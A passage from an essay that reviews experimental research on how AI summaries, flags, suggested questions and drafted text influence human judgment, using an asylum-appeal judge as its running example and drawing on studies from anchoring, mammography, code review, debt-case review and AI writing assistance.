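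These studies were small, with 42, 39 and 52 participants. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, recalculated their effects. All three were between 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations, but the lower ends of the confidence intervals were close to zero. The meta-analysis covered 29 studies with 8,549 participants. In the 19 studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, the anchor moved numerical legal decisions by an average of 0.58 standard deviations. In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, the average gap was 0.91 standard deviations. There were also some signs of publication bias, journals' tendency to print positive results, which would inflate these averages.

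Legal training did little to reduce the anchoring effect. In studies that included a group without an anchor, the effect was 0.49 standard deviations among legal professionals and 0.64 among laypeople, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Longer case descriptions reduced the effect slightly at most, from 0.55 for written cases of up to 1,000 words to 0.43 for longer ones.

The famous dice result may not be typical. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes from many fields, reports a large average effect that remains large after correction for extensive publication bias. But it also reports evidence of weaker effects, or none, when the anchor is a random number. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* describes a preregistered experiment (its hypotheses and analyses were fixed in advance) with 1,968 people. Anchors had less influence when they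 were less informative about the right answer, and when people felt they knew the subject well. An AI summary of a file is more like the asking price than the dice, because it is usually informative. That gives the judge a good reason to rely on it, but it also makes the summary's mistakes more influential.

These anchors were all numbers. Whether their effects carry over to a summary without numbers depends on why anchors work. According to the *selective accessibility* model, someone who considers whether a house is worth $83,900 calls to mind whatever supports that price, and these thoughts then shape the estimate. A contradiction on the first page could similarly bring to mind other reasons to doubt the appellant. *Scale distortion* theory holds instead that an anchor changes only the number people use to express their beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. If that is right, anchoring could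 lengthen a criminal sentence but would have little effect on a yes-or-no finding about whether someone is telling the truth.

Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence favors neither theory. The newer metastudy's results fit selective accessibility less well than the older idea that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Research on numerical anchors is therefore of limited use for predicting how a summary will affect a verdict.

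### How often AI summaries change what they summarize

A summary can steer its readers only if its tone or emphasis differs from the source's. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that the models they tested changed the overall sentiment in 26.42% of cases and favored the early part of the text in 10.12%.

An earlier version by Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives results for each model. Four models summarized 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon product reviews. Another model classified every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted a change in tone whenever the two labels differed. On product reviews, three of the models changed the tone in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and the fourth, Microsoft's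 small Phi-3-mini, in 34.5%. On interviews, all four changed it in 22% to 26% of cases. To measure emphasis, the researchers split each source into thirds and calculated how close each third was in meaning to the summary.

The direction of these changes matters as much as their number. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo made 7.9% of product reviews more positive and 8.1% more negative, so its changes nearly balanced out, though a shopper who relied on it would sometimes get the wrong impression of a product. Phi-3-mini made 10.7% more positive and 23.8% more negative. Only this second pattern looks like steering, because a store that relied on Phi-3-mini would make its range as a whole look worse than customers thought it was.

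Complete reversals were rare. Most changes were to or from neutral, and no model turned more than 2.2% of reviews from negative to positive. Some of the apparent changes may be mistakes by the classifying model. The models tested were small or old even when the study came out, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

Sentiment is also a crude measure for a court. A summary of the asylum file could match its overall tone perfectly and still leave the doctor's letter until the third page. The measure of emphasis is more relevant, but some pages of a legal file often deserve more weight than others, so equal coverage of every third would be an odd goal.

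The team also tested whether altered summaries change decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Of the summary readers, 84% said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals. The researchers had deliberately picked examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. The 32-percentage-point gap therefore shows the effect that badly distorted summaries can have, and most summaries in the study were far less distorted.

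### How summaries affect their readers

A summary can change attitudes even when it adds no information. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 American adults saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. A control group saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary at the top of the page or in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written it from the same 12 results, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

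Compared with the control group, people who saw the summary of benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale, and those who saw the summary of harms rated it 0.40 points lower. The summary of harms also lowered people's stated willingness to consume the product and shifted their policy views, each by about a third of a point. The summary of benefits had smaller effects on both measures, and those effects could be due to chance.

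The results give a rough idea of how large a real step in log-odds might be. The standard way to convert an effect from standard deviations to log-odds is to multiply it by π/√3, or about 1.81. The summaries had effects of 0.04 to 0.27 standard deviations, or about 0.08 to 0.49 in log-odds. The invented step of 0.30 falls near the middle of that range. Effects of this size would move a case with a 40% chance of refusal to between 42% and 52%. But these summaries were one-sided by design, and a court's summarizer would presumably have instructions to be fair.

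Position mattered less consistently. Moving the summary of harms from the top of the page to the middle roughly halved its effect on attitudes, but did not clearly change willingness to consume the product or views about policy.

People who knew less about the topic were swayed more by the summary of benefits, and people with more trust in AI generally responded more to both kinds of summary. The experiment was limited because participants couldn't click on the results and because half of them finished the whole study, including the questionnaire, in under five minutes.

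Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, looked more closely at what happens when people read both a summary and its source. Their 278 participants judged four products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They saw each product in three stages:

1. The title, picture and description from the product's Amazon page.
2. Either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves.
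3. Whichever of the two they had not yet seen.

After each stage, participants rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they would be to buy it for a friend. The researchers made a positive and a negative version of each Amazon summary by reversing its judgments, so "easy to use" in one became "difficult to use" in the other. The reviews were also either all positive or all negative, so a summary could agree with them or contradict them.

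On average, reading the summary moved attitudes 0.64 points in the direction of its tone and intentions to buy 0.61 points. The effect depended heavily on order and tone. For someone with an average prior rating, the regression estimates imply these shifts in attitude:

| Tone of AI summary | Summary read before reviews | Summary read after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |

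Part of the gap between the effects of negative and positive summaries may come from the scale, since a product that already looks good in its own sales description has little room to rise. The effect of order is also only partly anchoring, because a summary that comes after the reviews often repeats what the reader has just learned, and a sensible reader would react to it less. By the same logic, reviews should have less effect after a summary, but they moved people about equally in either position.

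When the summary and the reviews conflicted, the reviews had more influence. Averaged over both orders, reviews moved attitudes by about 1.4 points in these cases and summaries by about 0.7. When the two agreed, the figures were about 0.7 and 0.6. Wang and colleagues had predicted that people would side with the AI when the two conflicted. One participant explained, "I listen to people over AI." Although the summaries were extreme, in about half of all cases participants gave the product the same attitude rating after the summary as before it.

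The experiment measures how far each source moved people when they read it. That doesn't establish decisive influence, because a summary could move someone by a full point and the reviews could then undo the shift. To measure how much of the shift lasts, one could compare the final ratings of people who read the summary and then the reviews with the ratings of people who had read only the reviews. The three-stage design allows this comparison, but the main analyses measure immediate shifts.

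Participants also seemed to underestimate the summaries. After each product, they ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. They placed the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although it had moved them more than the reviews in about 27% to 28%. In roughly two-thirds of cases, the source they ranked higher was also the one that had moved them more. In nearly all the other cases, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had moved them more. This resembles the denials of the real estate agents, but the evidence is weaker because Wang and colleagues did not plan the analysis in advance, and because a person can find a summary unhelpful while knowing that it had an effect.

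In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate on a slider how strongly they believed a claim, before and after reading an AI response to it. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also shifted the strength of people's beliefs but were less likely to make people change sides. Participants moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, in many cases because they had misread it. The responses took a stance on the claim, which a summary in court should not do. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a measured, well-documented summary has little influence.

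An AI overview that gives a false answer can do harm. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people to use a search engine to answer one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps with lower back pain. One group saw ordinary search results. A second group also saw an AI overview at the top, rigged to give the wrong answer when a participant asked the question directly. A third group had the rigged overview and a chatbot that coached them in checking sources but did not answer the medical question.

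| Search page | Correct answers | Opened at least one result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Results and false AI overview | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| Results, false overview and coaching chatbot | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The false overview reduced correct answers by almost 23 percentage points, and people who saw it were about as confident in their answers as those who didn't. The larger effect is not surprising, because the overview answered the question participants had to decide, which made it closer to a note reading "dismiss" than to a summary of the file. The overview also made people less likely to open any results, where they would have found evidence that it was wrong.

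### What carries over to a judge

The participants in these experiments on AI summaries were online volunteers with a few minutes to spend and nothing at stake. The judge in the appeal knows her field, reads the file, hears both parties, has days to decide and must give reasons that a higher court can review. Requarth points out that no one has yet tracked whether the thinking of professionals, even scientists, shifts without their noticing when they use AI in their own field.

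Holvast and Mascini's experiment with clerks' memos suggests that judges are susceptible too. But the judges worked from a short fictional case, and a clerk's memo probably carries more authority than an AI summary.

Reading the whole file should help. In Wang and colleagues' study, four short reviews were enough to outweigh a summary that contradicted them. An accurate but selective summary is harder to correct because it doesn't contradict the file, which does contain the two dates. A judge who reads the file after the summary will find her first impression confirmed, and may not ask whether the discrepancy was important enough for the first page. The asking price still influenced the real estate agents, even though they had seen the house and had detailed information about it.

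It is less clear how much hearing both sides protects a judge. Xu and colleagues' search pages always included results about both benefits and harms, yet a one-sided summary still shifted attitudes. But those results were brief and nobody was arguing for them, whereas a lawyer can explain why the doctor's letter matters and keep returning to it. Bystranowski and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis of negotiation experiments in which anchors had a smaller average effect when there were competing numbers, though the difference was not statistically significant. A lawyer's account could similarly weaken a summary's effect, provided the judge has not settled on a version of events before the hearing.

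Days of deliberation might weaken a first impression or entrench it. The experiments on AI summaries measured judgments within minutes, so they cannot show which happens. In the anchoring metastudy, a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference, while giving people a second mental task made anchoring stronger. A page break is a very short delay, but the second result is relevant to a busy tribunal, where a judge who nominally has a week for each appeal may have many others to decide in the same week.

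Expertise probably protects a judge more on some parts of a case than on others. People who felt knowledgeable were less prone to anchoring in the metastudy, and Xu and colleagues found that familiarity with a topic gave some protection against the summary of benefits. An asylum judge knows the law and has seen many similar claims, but she starts out knowing nothing about this appellant, and the summary covers the facts of the individual case.

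How much a summary matters also depends on what else affects the decision. Dyevre notes that studies of asylum and immigration cases found extreme differences between judges, even though cases were randomly assigned. For one appellant, which judge hears the case could easily matter more than which summarizer is used. Over many cases, though, differences between judges can average out, while a consistent bias in the summarizer would remain.

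### Reading the source first, and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to read the source before the summary. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the summary's immediate effect on attitudes from about 0.89 points to 0.39, averaged over positive and negative summaries. A negative summary still moved attitudes by 0.62 points when people had read the reviews first.

The order of reading may not fully explain the result. Participants rated each product before seeing the second source, so those who read the reviews first had already committed to an opinion when they saw the summary. Writing down a provisional view may have protected them as much as reading the reviews first did. A court could easily require both, but the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone.

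It also doesn't show that reading the source first leads to better judgments. The dog leash had no correct rating, and the participants who resisted a late summary might have been ignoring useful information. Four product reviews are a small sample of customers' opinions, so an accurate summary of hundreds of reviews could be the better guide. In the asylum appeal, by contrast, the file itself is the evidence, so if the summary conflicts with it, the judge has more reason to rely on the file.

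Reading the source documents first takes time. Four reviews take a minute or two to read, but the asylum file runs to 400 pages, and a judge who has read all of them may no longer need a summary. She could first read a few central documents, such as the two interviews and the medical evidence, and then use the summary to find her way through the rest. This compromise seems sensible but is untested. Someone also has to decide which documents are central, and if the AI does, the same selection problem arises at an earlier step.

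Encouraging people to check sources is less effective than making them read the sources. Bink and colleagues' coaching chatbot taught recognized techniques, such as looking up who stands behind a website. Almost everyone in that group used it, and several participants said it made them think. Yet the group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people with ordinary search results, and its members were the least likely to open any result. Participants spent about three minutes on average talking to the chatbot, usually before they searched, and many of them seem to have had little patience left to read the evidence.

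Across all three groups, 62% of those who opened at least one result answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who opened none. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of opening results, because the group with ordinary results opened the most pages and was also the only one without a false overview. More careful people may also be more likely both to open pages and to answer correctly.

Making readers more suspicious of AI may not help much either. Wang and colleagues' participants already ranked the summaries well below the reviews but were still influenced by them. The researchers suggest showing people afterwards which source actually influenced them. A tribunal could do something similar by having judges record a provisional view before and after reading each summary, although this would add work to every case.

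Alessa and colleagues tested 18 methods for making the summaries themselves more faithful. One of the more promising had the model summarize the beginning, middle and end of a text separately and give each about a third of the final length. Others told the model to avoid bias or adjusted its choice of words. According to UC San Diego, some methods worked for particular models and tasks, but none worked everywhere, and some made the output less reliable in other respects. Giving each part equal space would at least keep a document near the end of the asylum file from being left out, but it would not make the model give the doctor's letter more weight than the pages around it.

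## Experiments on AI flags, suggested questions and drafts

A summary replaces part of the judge's reading, while flags, suggested questions and drafts affect narrower parts of her work. A flag draws her attention to particular pages, a suggested question affects what the appellant gets a chance to explain, and a draft gives her a text to start from. Each could push decisions in one direction without stating a conclusion. Flags would do so if she read the unmarked pages less carefully and those pages tended to favor one side. Questions would do so if they repeatedly focused on the weak points of an account, and drafts would do so if she corrected the wording but kept the points the AI had chosen.

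### Marks on scans

Since the late 1990s, radiologists have used computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which flags areas of a scan that might be abnormal and leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist.

In an early British trial, 50 readers judged 180 sets of mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, both with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The marks had no significant effect on average accuracy. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed the trial in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). They found that about 28% of individual decisions on whether to recall a patient for more tests differed between the two readings. Experts also change their minds when they see the same scan twice, so the marks can't explain all of these differences.

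The trial included few cancers that the software had missed. Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked the cancer correctly in 10 of those 30 cases, marked only the wrong places in 11 and marked nothing in 9. Twenty readers judged the 60 cases with the marks. They missed so many cancers that the researchers recruited another 19 readers to judge the same cases without marks.

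| Type of case | Correct decisions with marks | Correct decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The largest gap, 25 percentage points, is for cancers without marks. In ordinary use, the software marked around 90% of cancers but put about two marks on every case, most of them false alarms. The absence of marks could therefore be more informative than their presence, and readers seem to have taken it as reassurance, although the makers had not designed the software for that use. The readers were told to examine the films before looking at the marks, so seeing the source first may not be enough to prevent the problem.

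The table probably overstates the effect of missing marks. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with marks recalled fewer patients in every row, including patients whose cancers the software had marked correctly. These readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. To compare the rows, we can use the log-odds of recall, which were lower in the group with marks by 1.16 for unmarked cancers and by 0.54 to 0.76 in the other four rows. This suggests that only roughly 0.4 to 0.6 of the difference is specific to unmarked cancers, which is still more than the invented step of 0.30 in the asylum example.

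Some readers didn't realize how badly the software was doing. Ten of the twenty filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and five of those ten thought the software's marks had been more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting.

Eye tracking offers one explanation for the missed cancers. Drew and colleagues (2012) had 47 people without medical training search for targets hidden in noisy images. For some of them, software marked 75% of the targets. These people looked at less of each image and missed unmarked targets more often than people without marks. In a second experiment, the marks helped people identify a target instead of finding it. People with marks again looked at less of the image, but they didn't miss significantly more of the unmarked targets.

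*The message matters* (2024) describes the same pattern across several later experiments and calls it the over-reliance effect. Correct marks reduce missed cancers, but when the software fails, people miss more cancers than they would without it.

Warnings can help if they are strong enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) told participants in one experiment about either the benefits or the drawbacks of the detection software, and this made no difference. In a second experiment, a stronger warning and fuller instructions reduced over-reliance. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" under each of a tribunal's lists of flags would probably have little effect.

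### Newer evidence from radiology

Current AI systems are better than the software of 2004, and they produce better results. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms with and without AI support. The AI gave suspicious regions a score from 1 to 100. With AI support, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the area of the cancer. Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their attention shifted as it had in the earlier experiments, but here the shift helped because the AI usually pointed to the right place.

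Half of these mammograms showed cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. In an editorial on the study, summarized by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe called the improvement "modest" and asked for tests in a real screening population. When almost no scans show cancer, a reader has much less reason to keep searching the areas the AI left unmarked.

Radiologists in a pilot study searched more widely when X-rays were marked. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes around suspected nodules and at least two weeks later without them. On X-rays with a correct box, the radiologists found the nodule sooner with the box visible. They also took about five seconds longer and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.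 They always saw the boxes in the first reading, so practice may account for some of the difference.

The three radiologists reacted very differently to missing boxes. Twelve of the X-rays showed a nodule but had no boxes at all. One radiologist judged 8 of these correctly in the session without boxes, but only 2 in the session where other X-rays had boxes. The other two did slightly better in the session with boxes, going from 7 to 8 and from 5 to 7. Together they got 20 of 36 readings right without boxes and 17 with them, so the total fell only slightly even though one radiologist did much worse. A tribunal that tested a flagging tool by its average effect on judges could miss a large effect on one of them.

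The best evidence on outcomes comes from MASAI, a large randomized trial in Swedish breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared AI support with the standard reading of each scan by two radiologists. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between two rounds of screening, some of which the earlier reading missed. According to ReachMD's *AI-Supported Mammography Met Noninferiority For Interval Cancers* (2026), there were 1.55 per 1,000 participants with AI and 1.76 without. The trial showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse on this measure. AI-supported screening also detected a larger share of cancers, and The ASCO Post reports that screening cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

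MASAI does not isolate the effect of marks because, as Lund University explains, the AI also sorted scans by risk to decide whether one or two radiologists would read them. Still, if marks caused serious inattention in practice, the AI group should have had more interval cancers, and it didn't. The result depends on having a good tool. Missed cancers eventually come to light, so a screening program can find out how good its tool is, but a tribunal rarely gets such feedback.

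### Flags on computer code

Reading a program for faults resembles reading a case file more closely than reading a scan does. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 short programs and asked 29 developers to review them. For each program, a developer had one of three starting points:

1. No help.
2. A review by ChatGPT, which mentioned 42% of the planted faults on average.
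3. A review that mentioned every planted fault. The researchers wrote it themselves and presented it as AI output.

ChatGPT's review changed how developers searched for planted faults but not the median share they reported, which was 50% with or without the review. Developers who had the review kept most of ChatGPT's comments and added few discoveries of their own.

Developers without help commented on 484 different lines of code in total, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review. The unaided reviewers differed more from one another, so a team of them would have covered more of the code. Testing a single reviewer cannot reveal this loss of coverage. Similarly, three judges who hear an appeal together may lose some of the benefit of having a panel if they all start from the same list of flags.

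The final reports contained 11.8 issues on average with the ChatGPT reviews and 7.7 without them, but two outside developers rated the extra issues as less serious than the planted ones. ChatGPT missed a conversion to base 16 that used base 8, for example, but suggested adding explanations to code that was already fairly clear. In the asylum appeal, a similar tool might list many trivial discrepancies and distract the judge from a serious one.

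When the AI's review listed all the planted faults, developers kept nearly everything in it and so reported nearly all the faults. They saved no time, because they checked the comments against the code. This suggests that judges can verify an AI's flags, but such checks don't cover anything the AI failed to flag.

The experiment was small, and its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall in the number of planted faults found. It used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industry study of 4,335 proposed code changes. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that some were wrong or irrelevant, and the changes took longer to complete. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has submitted one. A judge could do the same with flags by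 listing the points she doubts before opening the AI's list.

### A court task where AI help improved accuracy

Worledge and colleagues' study of default judgments is the most direct evidence that AI can help people review legal files. A default judgment is one that a court grants because the defendant has not responded. In Los Angeles, court staff have about four minutes to check each debt case against more than a dozen requirements.

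The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and then gave each of them 12 real debt cases, with up to 10 minutes per case. The students decided whether each case met seven legal requirements. Half the students, chosen at random, also saw the AI assistant's output. For each part of a requirement, the assistant gave a verdict of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", a short explanation and quotations linked to the original pages.

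| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% |
| Amount requested consistent with the complaint | 90% | 91% |

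Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the time spent on each requirement fell by about a quarter. Only the first three gains in the table are statistically significant on their own. For these requirements, the reader has to search many pages for a specific fact, and the assistant's quotation is quick to check.

Across those three requirements, reviewers with AI caught 55 of 65 real defects, and reviewers without it caught 53. Reviewers with AI wrongly found fault with about 41 sound filings, compared with about 93 for those without it. These figures are rough estimates calculated from the published precision and recall rates. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which benefits the companies that file the claims. This shift is not steering, because the evidence warranted it.

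On the last requirement, accuracy hardly changed because two changes in the reviewers' decisions almost canceled each other out. With AI, reviewers caught 17 of 18 genuine inconsistencies, up from 11, but wrongly faulted about five more sound requests. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much worse it is to order someone to pay too much than to delay a valid claim. On two other requirements, reviewers caught no more defects with AI than without it. They caught 12 of 19 problems with the debtor's address, against 13 without AI, and 3 of 6 gaps in the chain of ownership either way. These numbers are too small to tell whether the assistant made any difference.

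The students with AI accepted some of the assistant's mistakes on points that students without AI got right, but caught most of them. They were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. The exception was again the consistency of the request.

The checklist may partly explain why these reviewers did not suffer in the way that the mammogram readers did. Every requirement needed an answer, so none could be missed just because the assistant didn't mention it, and even a verdict of "Satisfied" came with a quotation to check. A tool that only lists inconsistencies gives the judge nothing to check on the pages it passes over. The requirements in the debt cases also have fairly clear answers, while no statute lists everything that could matter to an asylum seeker's credibility.

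The assistant's verdicts are more than subtasks in the strict sense, since each states a conclusion on part of the case. Worledge and colleagues mention an earlier experiment closer to pure flagging, in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

All of this evidence comes from students in a single session. Court staff know the work better but have less time, and they might check the quotations less carefully after the assistant has been right in a few hundred cases. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court that could show whether this happens.

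### Questions that create the evidence

Flags direct attention to evidence that already exists, but questions at a hearing produce new evidence. A doctor's letter that the judge overlooks stays in the file, where the lawyer or a higher court can still find it. But if nobody asks the appellant how she kept track of dates in detention, the record won't contain her answer. An appeal court that reads the transcript will see many questions about dates and may conclude that the dates were the main issue.

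The wording of a question can also change the answer. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974) showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, replacing "hit" with another verb for some students. The average estimate was about 41 miles per hour with "smashed", 34 with "hit" and 32 with "contacted".

Students who were unsure of the speed may simply have taken the verb as a hint. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment with 150 students, who watched a short film of an accident. A third heard the question with "smashed", a third with "hit" and a third heard no question about speed. A week later, the researchers asked the students whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group without the question. The verb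 seems to have affected what the students remembered, or at least how they filled gaps in their memory.

The appellant's memories are her own and matter far more to her than a film does to a student, which may protect them from suggestion. But she is recalling events from years ago, perhaps through an interpreter. The question "Why did you change the date?" presumes that she changed it, whereas "What can you tell us about when this happened?" does not. If she accepts the premise that she changed the date, the judge has a new statement that supports the flag.

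An AI system that conducts the conversation can have a larger effect. Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then asked them 25 questions about it, five of which were misleading. Some participants answered the questions in a survey, while others answered a language-model chatbot that confirmed their wrong answers. Participants who used the chatbot formed about 1.7 times as many false memories as those who took the survey, and more than three times as many as a control group. The difference between the chatbot and the survey suggests that the reaction to an answer matters as well as the question.

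The researchers made the questions misleading on purpose, and the AI put them to the witness directly, with no human in between. In the appeal, the judge can reword or drop a suggested question, but she may not, because each question can look fair on its own even if the list as a whole is lopsided.

A good experiment on suggested questions would need volunteers whose true history the researchers know. Some could describe a real event from their lives and others an invented one, each with a file of documents. An interviewer would question each volunteer with an AI's list of questions, a human assistant's list or no list, assigned at random. People who had not seen the lists would then judge the transcripts. If their verdicts differed between the groups, the questions must have changed the evidence, because the lists could not have influenced these judges directly. A further group of interviewers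 could give their own verdicts, which would show how much the list also affects the person who uses it.

Such an experiment should count both leading questions and topics that never came up. It should also measure accuracy, because AI questions might reveal more invented stories or give more truthful people the chance to clear up a discrepancy, and a tribunal would want both. Leading wording is probably easier to fix than omissions, since a lawyer can read the short list of questions before the hearing if the tribunal discloses it, whereas finding a missing question requires knowledge of the file.

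### Drafts and the writer's opinions

In the appeal, the AI only polishes reasons that the judge has written. Tools that suggest the next sentence or supply a full draft have more opportunity to introduce ideas.

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested text for or against social media. The suggestions affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

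Bhat and colleagues used logs from this experiment to study how the influence works. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because they spent much of the time reading suggestions. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the post were about four times as high. Counting only text the writers typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, so a record of accepted suggestions would miss some of the influence.

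Those ratios somewhat exaggerate the assistant's effect, because it based its suggestions on what the person had already typed. Someone who began to write about loneliness would also see suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more reliable. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and isolation than people who wrote alone, and people with the positive one wrote more about staying in touch and making connections across the world. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than the group without AI, much as the developers with ChatGPT's review commented on fewer lines.

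The interviews suggest why the writers still felt in control. They stopped asking themselves what they thought and instead asked whether they agreed with the suggestion. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". A judge could reason the same way. If a draft correctly says that the appellant gave two dates, she can confirm this and keep the sentence without asking whether she would have mentioned the dates herself.

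Some participants who rejected a suggestion were still influenced by it, because they went on to argue against it and so wrote about a topic the AI had chosen. But three of the 19 people interviewed found the assistant mainly intrusive, and one of them, a trained writer, typed quickly to keep it from interrupting.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended the work to political questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. In two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, biased suggestions again moved people's attitudes toward the AI's position, and most participants did not notice the bias. Showing people similar arguments as ordinary text had less effect, so writing with the suggestions seems to matter. Warning people beforehand, or telling them about the bias afterwards, did not remove the shift.

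These experiments used deliberately biased assistants and people with no duty to be impartial. A judge who writes her reasons after the hearing has usually formed a view already, so an AI that polishes her draft may affect only how she expresses it. But judges sometimes discover while writing that their reasoning doesn't support the decision. If the AI changes "unsure about dates" to "inconsistent on a material point", it could hide the uncertainty that would have made her reconsider.

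### When professionals edit drafts

Doctors often fail to correct faulty AI drafts of messages to patients, even though a patient may act on the errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and only one doctor corrected all four. This is clear overreliance, though the patients were fictional and the doctors may have taken less care than usual.

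Chen and colleagues (2024) had six cancer specialists answer simulated questions from patients, first without help and later by editing drafts from GPT-4. The median length was 34 words for the unaided replies, 169 for the drafts and 160 for the edited replies. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to the unaided replies. Much of the extra material was probably useful, since the drafts often gave patients more information and advice. But most of the content still came from the drafts, even after the doctors had edited them. A court that compares AI drafts with their final versions should not treat a few edits as evidence of independent reasoning.

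AI suggestions that change the text of a judgment may not change the decision. The clearest test of this is a randomized trial by Thakkar and colleagues (2025) on more than 20,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. An AI system read each selected review and privately sent the reviewer suggestions for improving it. The system pointed out vague criticism, questions that the paper already seemed to answer and unprofessional remarks. It did not suggest a score or say whether the conference should accept the paper, and reviewers could ignore its suggestions.

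Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions in total. Evaluators who did not know which version was which usually preferred the revised one. Authors and reviewers also wrote longer replies to each other in the discussion that followed. Yet the feedback had no statistically significant effect on the conference's acceptance rate.

This is good evidence that AI help can change many texts without pushing decisions in one direction. Several features of the trial made such a push less likely. The reviewers had read the paper and written an opinion before they saw the feedback, and a senior member of the conference weighed the views of each paper's several reviewers. The feedback was about clarity and tone, and could sharpen a criticism as easily as remove one.

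However, an unchanged acceptance rate does not rule out decisive influence on individual papers, because shifts toward acceptance and rejection could cancel out, as opposite shifts nearly did in the Dane County bail study. The bail researchers could detect the shifts from how often the judge agreed with the algorithm, but the ICLR system made no recommendations to compare decisions with. Researchers could instead have two independent committees judge the same papers, one with AI feedback and one without. They could then check whether these committees disagree more often than two committees that both work without AI feedback.

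## Studies comparing help with evidence and help with conclusions

The main reason to think the five subtasks in the asylum appeal are safer than a recommendation is that the judge still has to get from the evidence to a decision herself. Engineers have tested a similar idea for decades on people who operate aircraft, drones and industrial plants. In three recent studies, people received AI help with questions of fact and judgment, which is closer to what a judge does.

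### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a framework for deciding which jobs to automate and how far. It divides a machine's possible help into four stages, shown here with a medical example:

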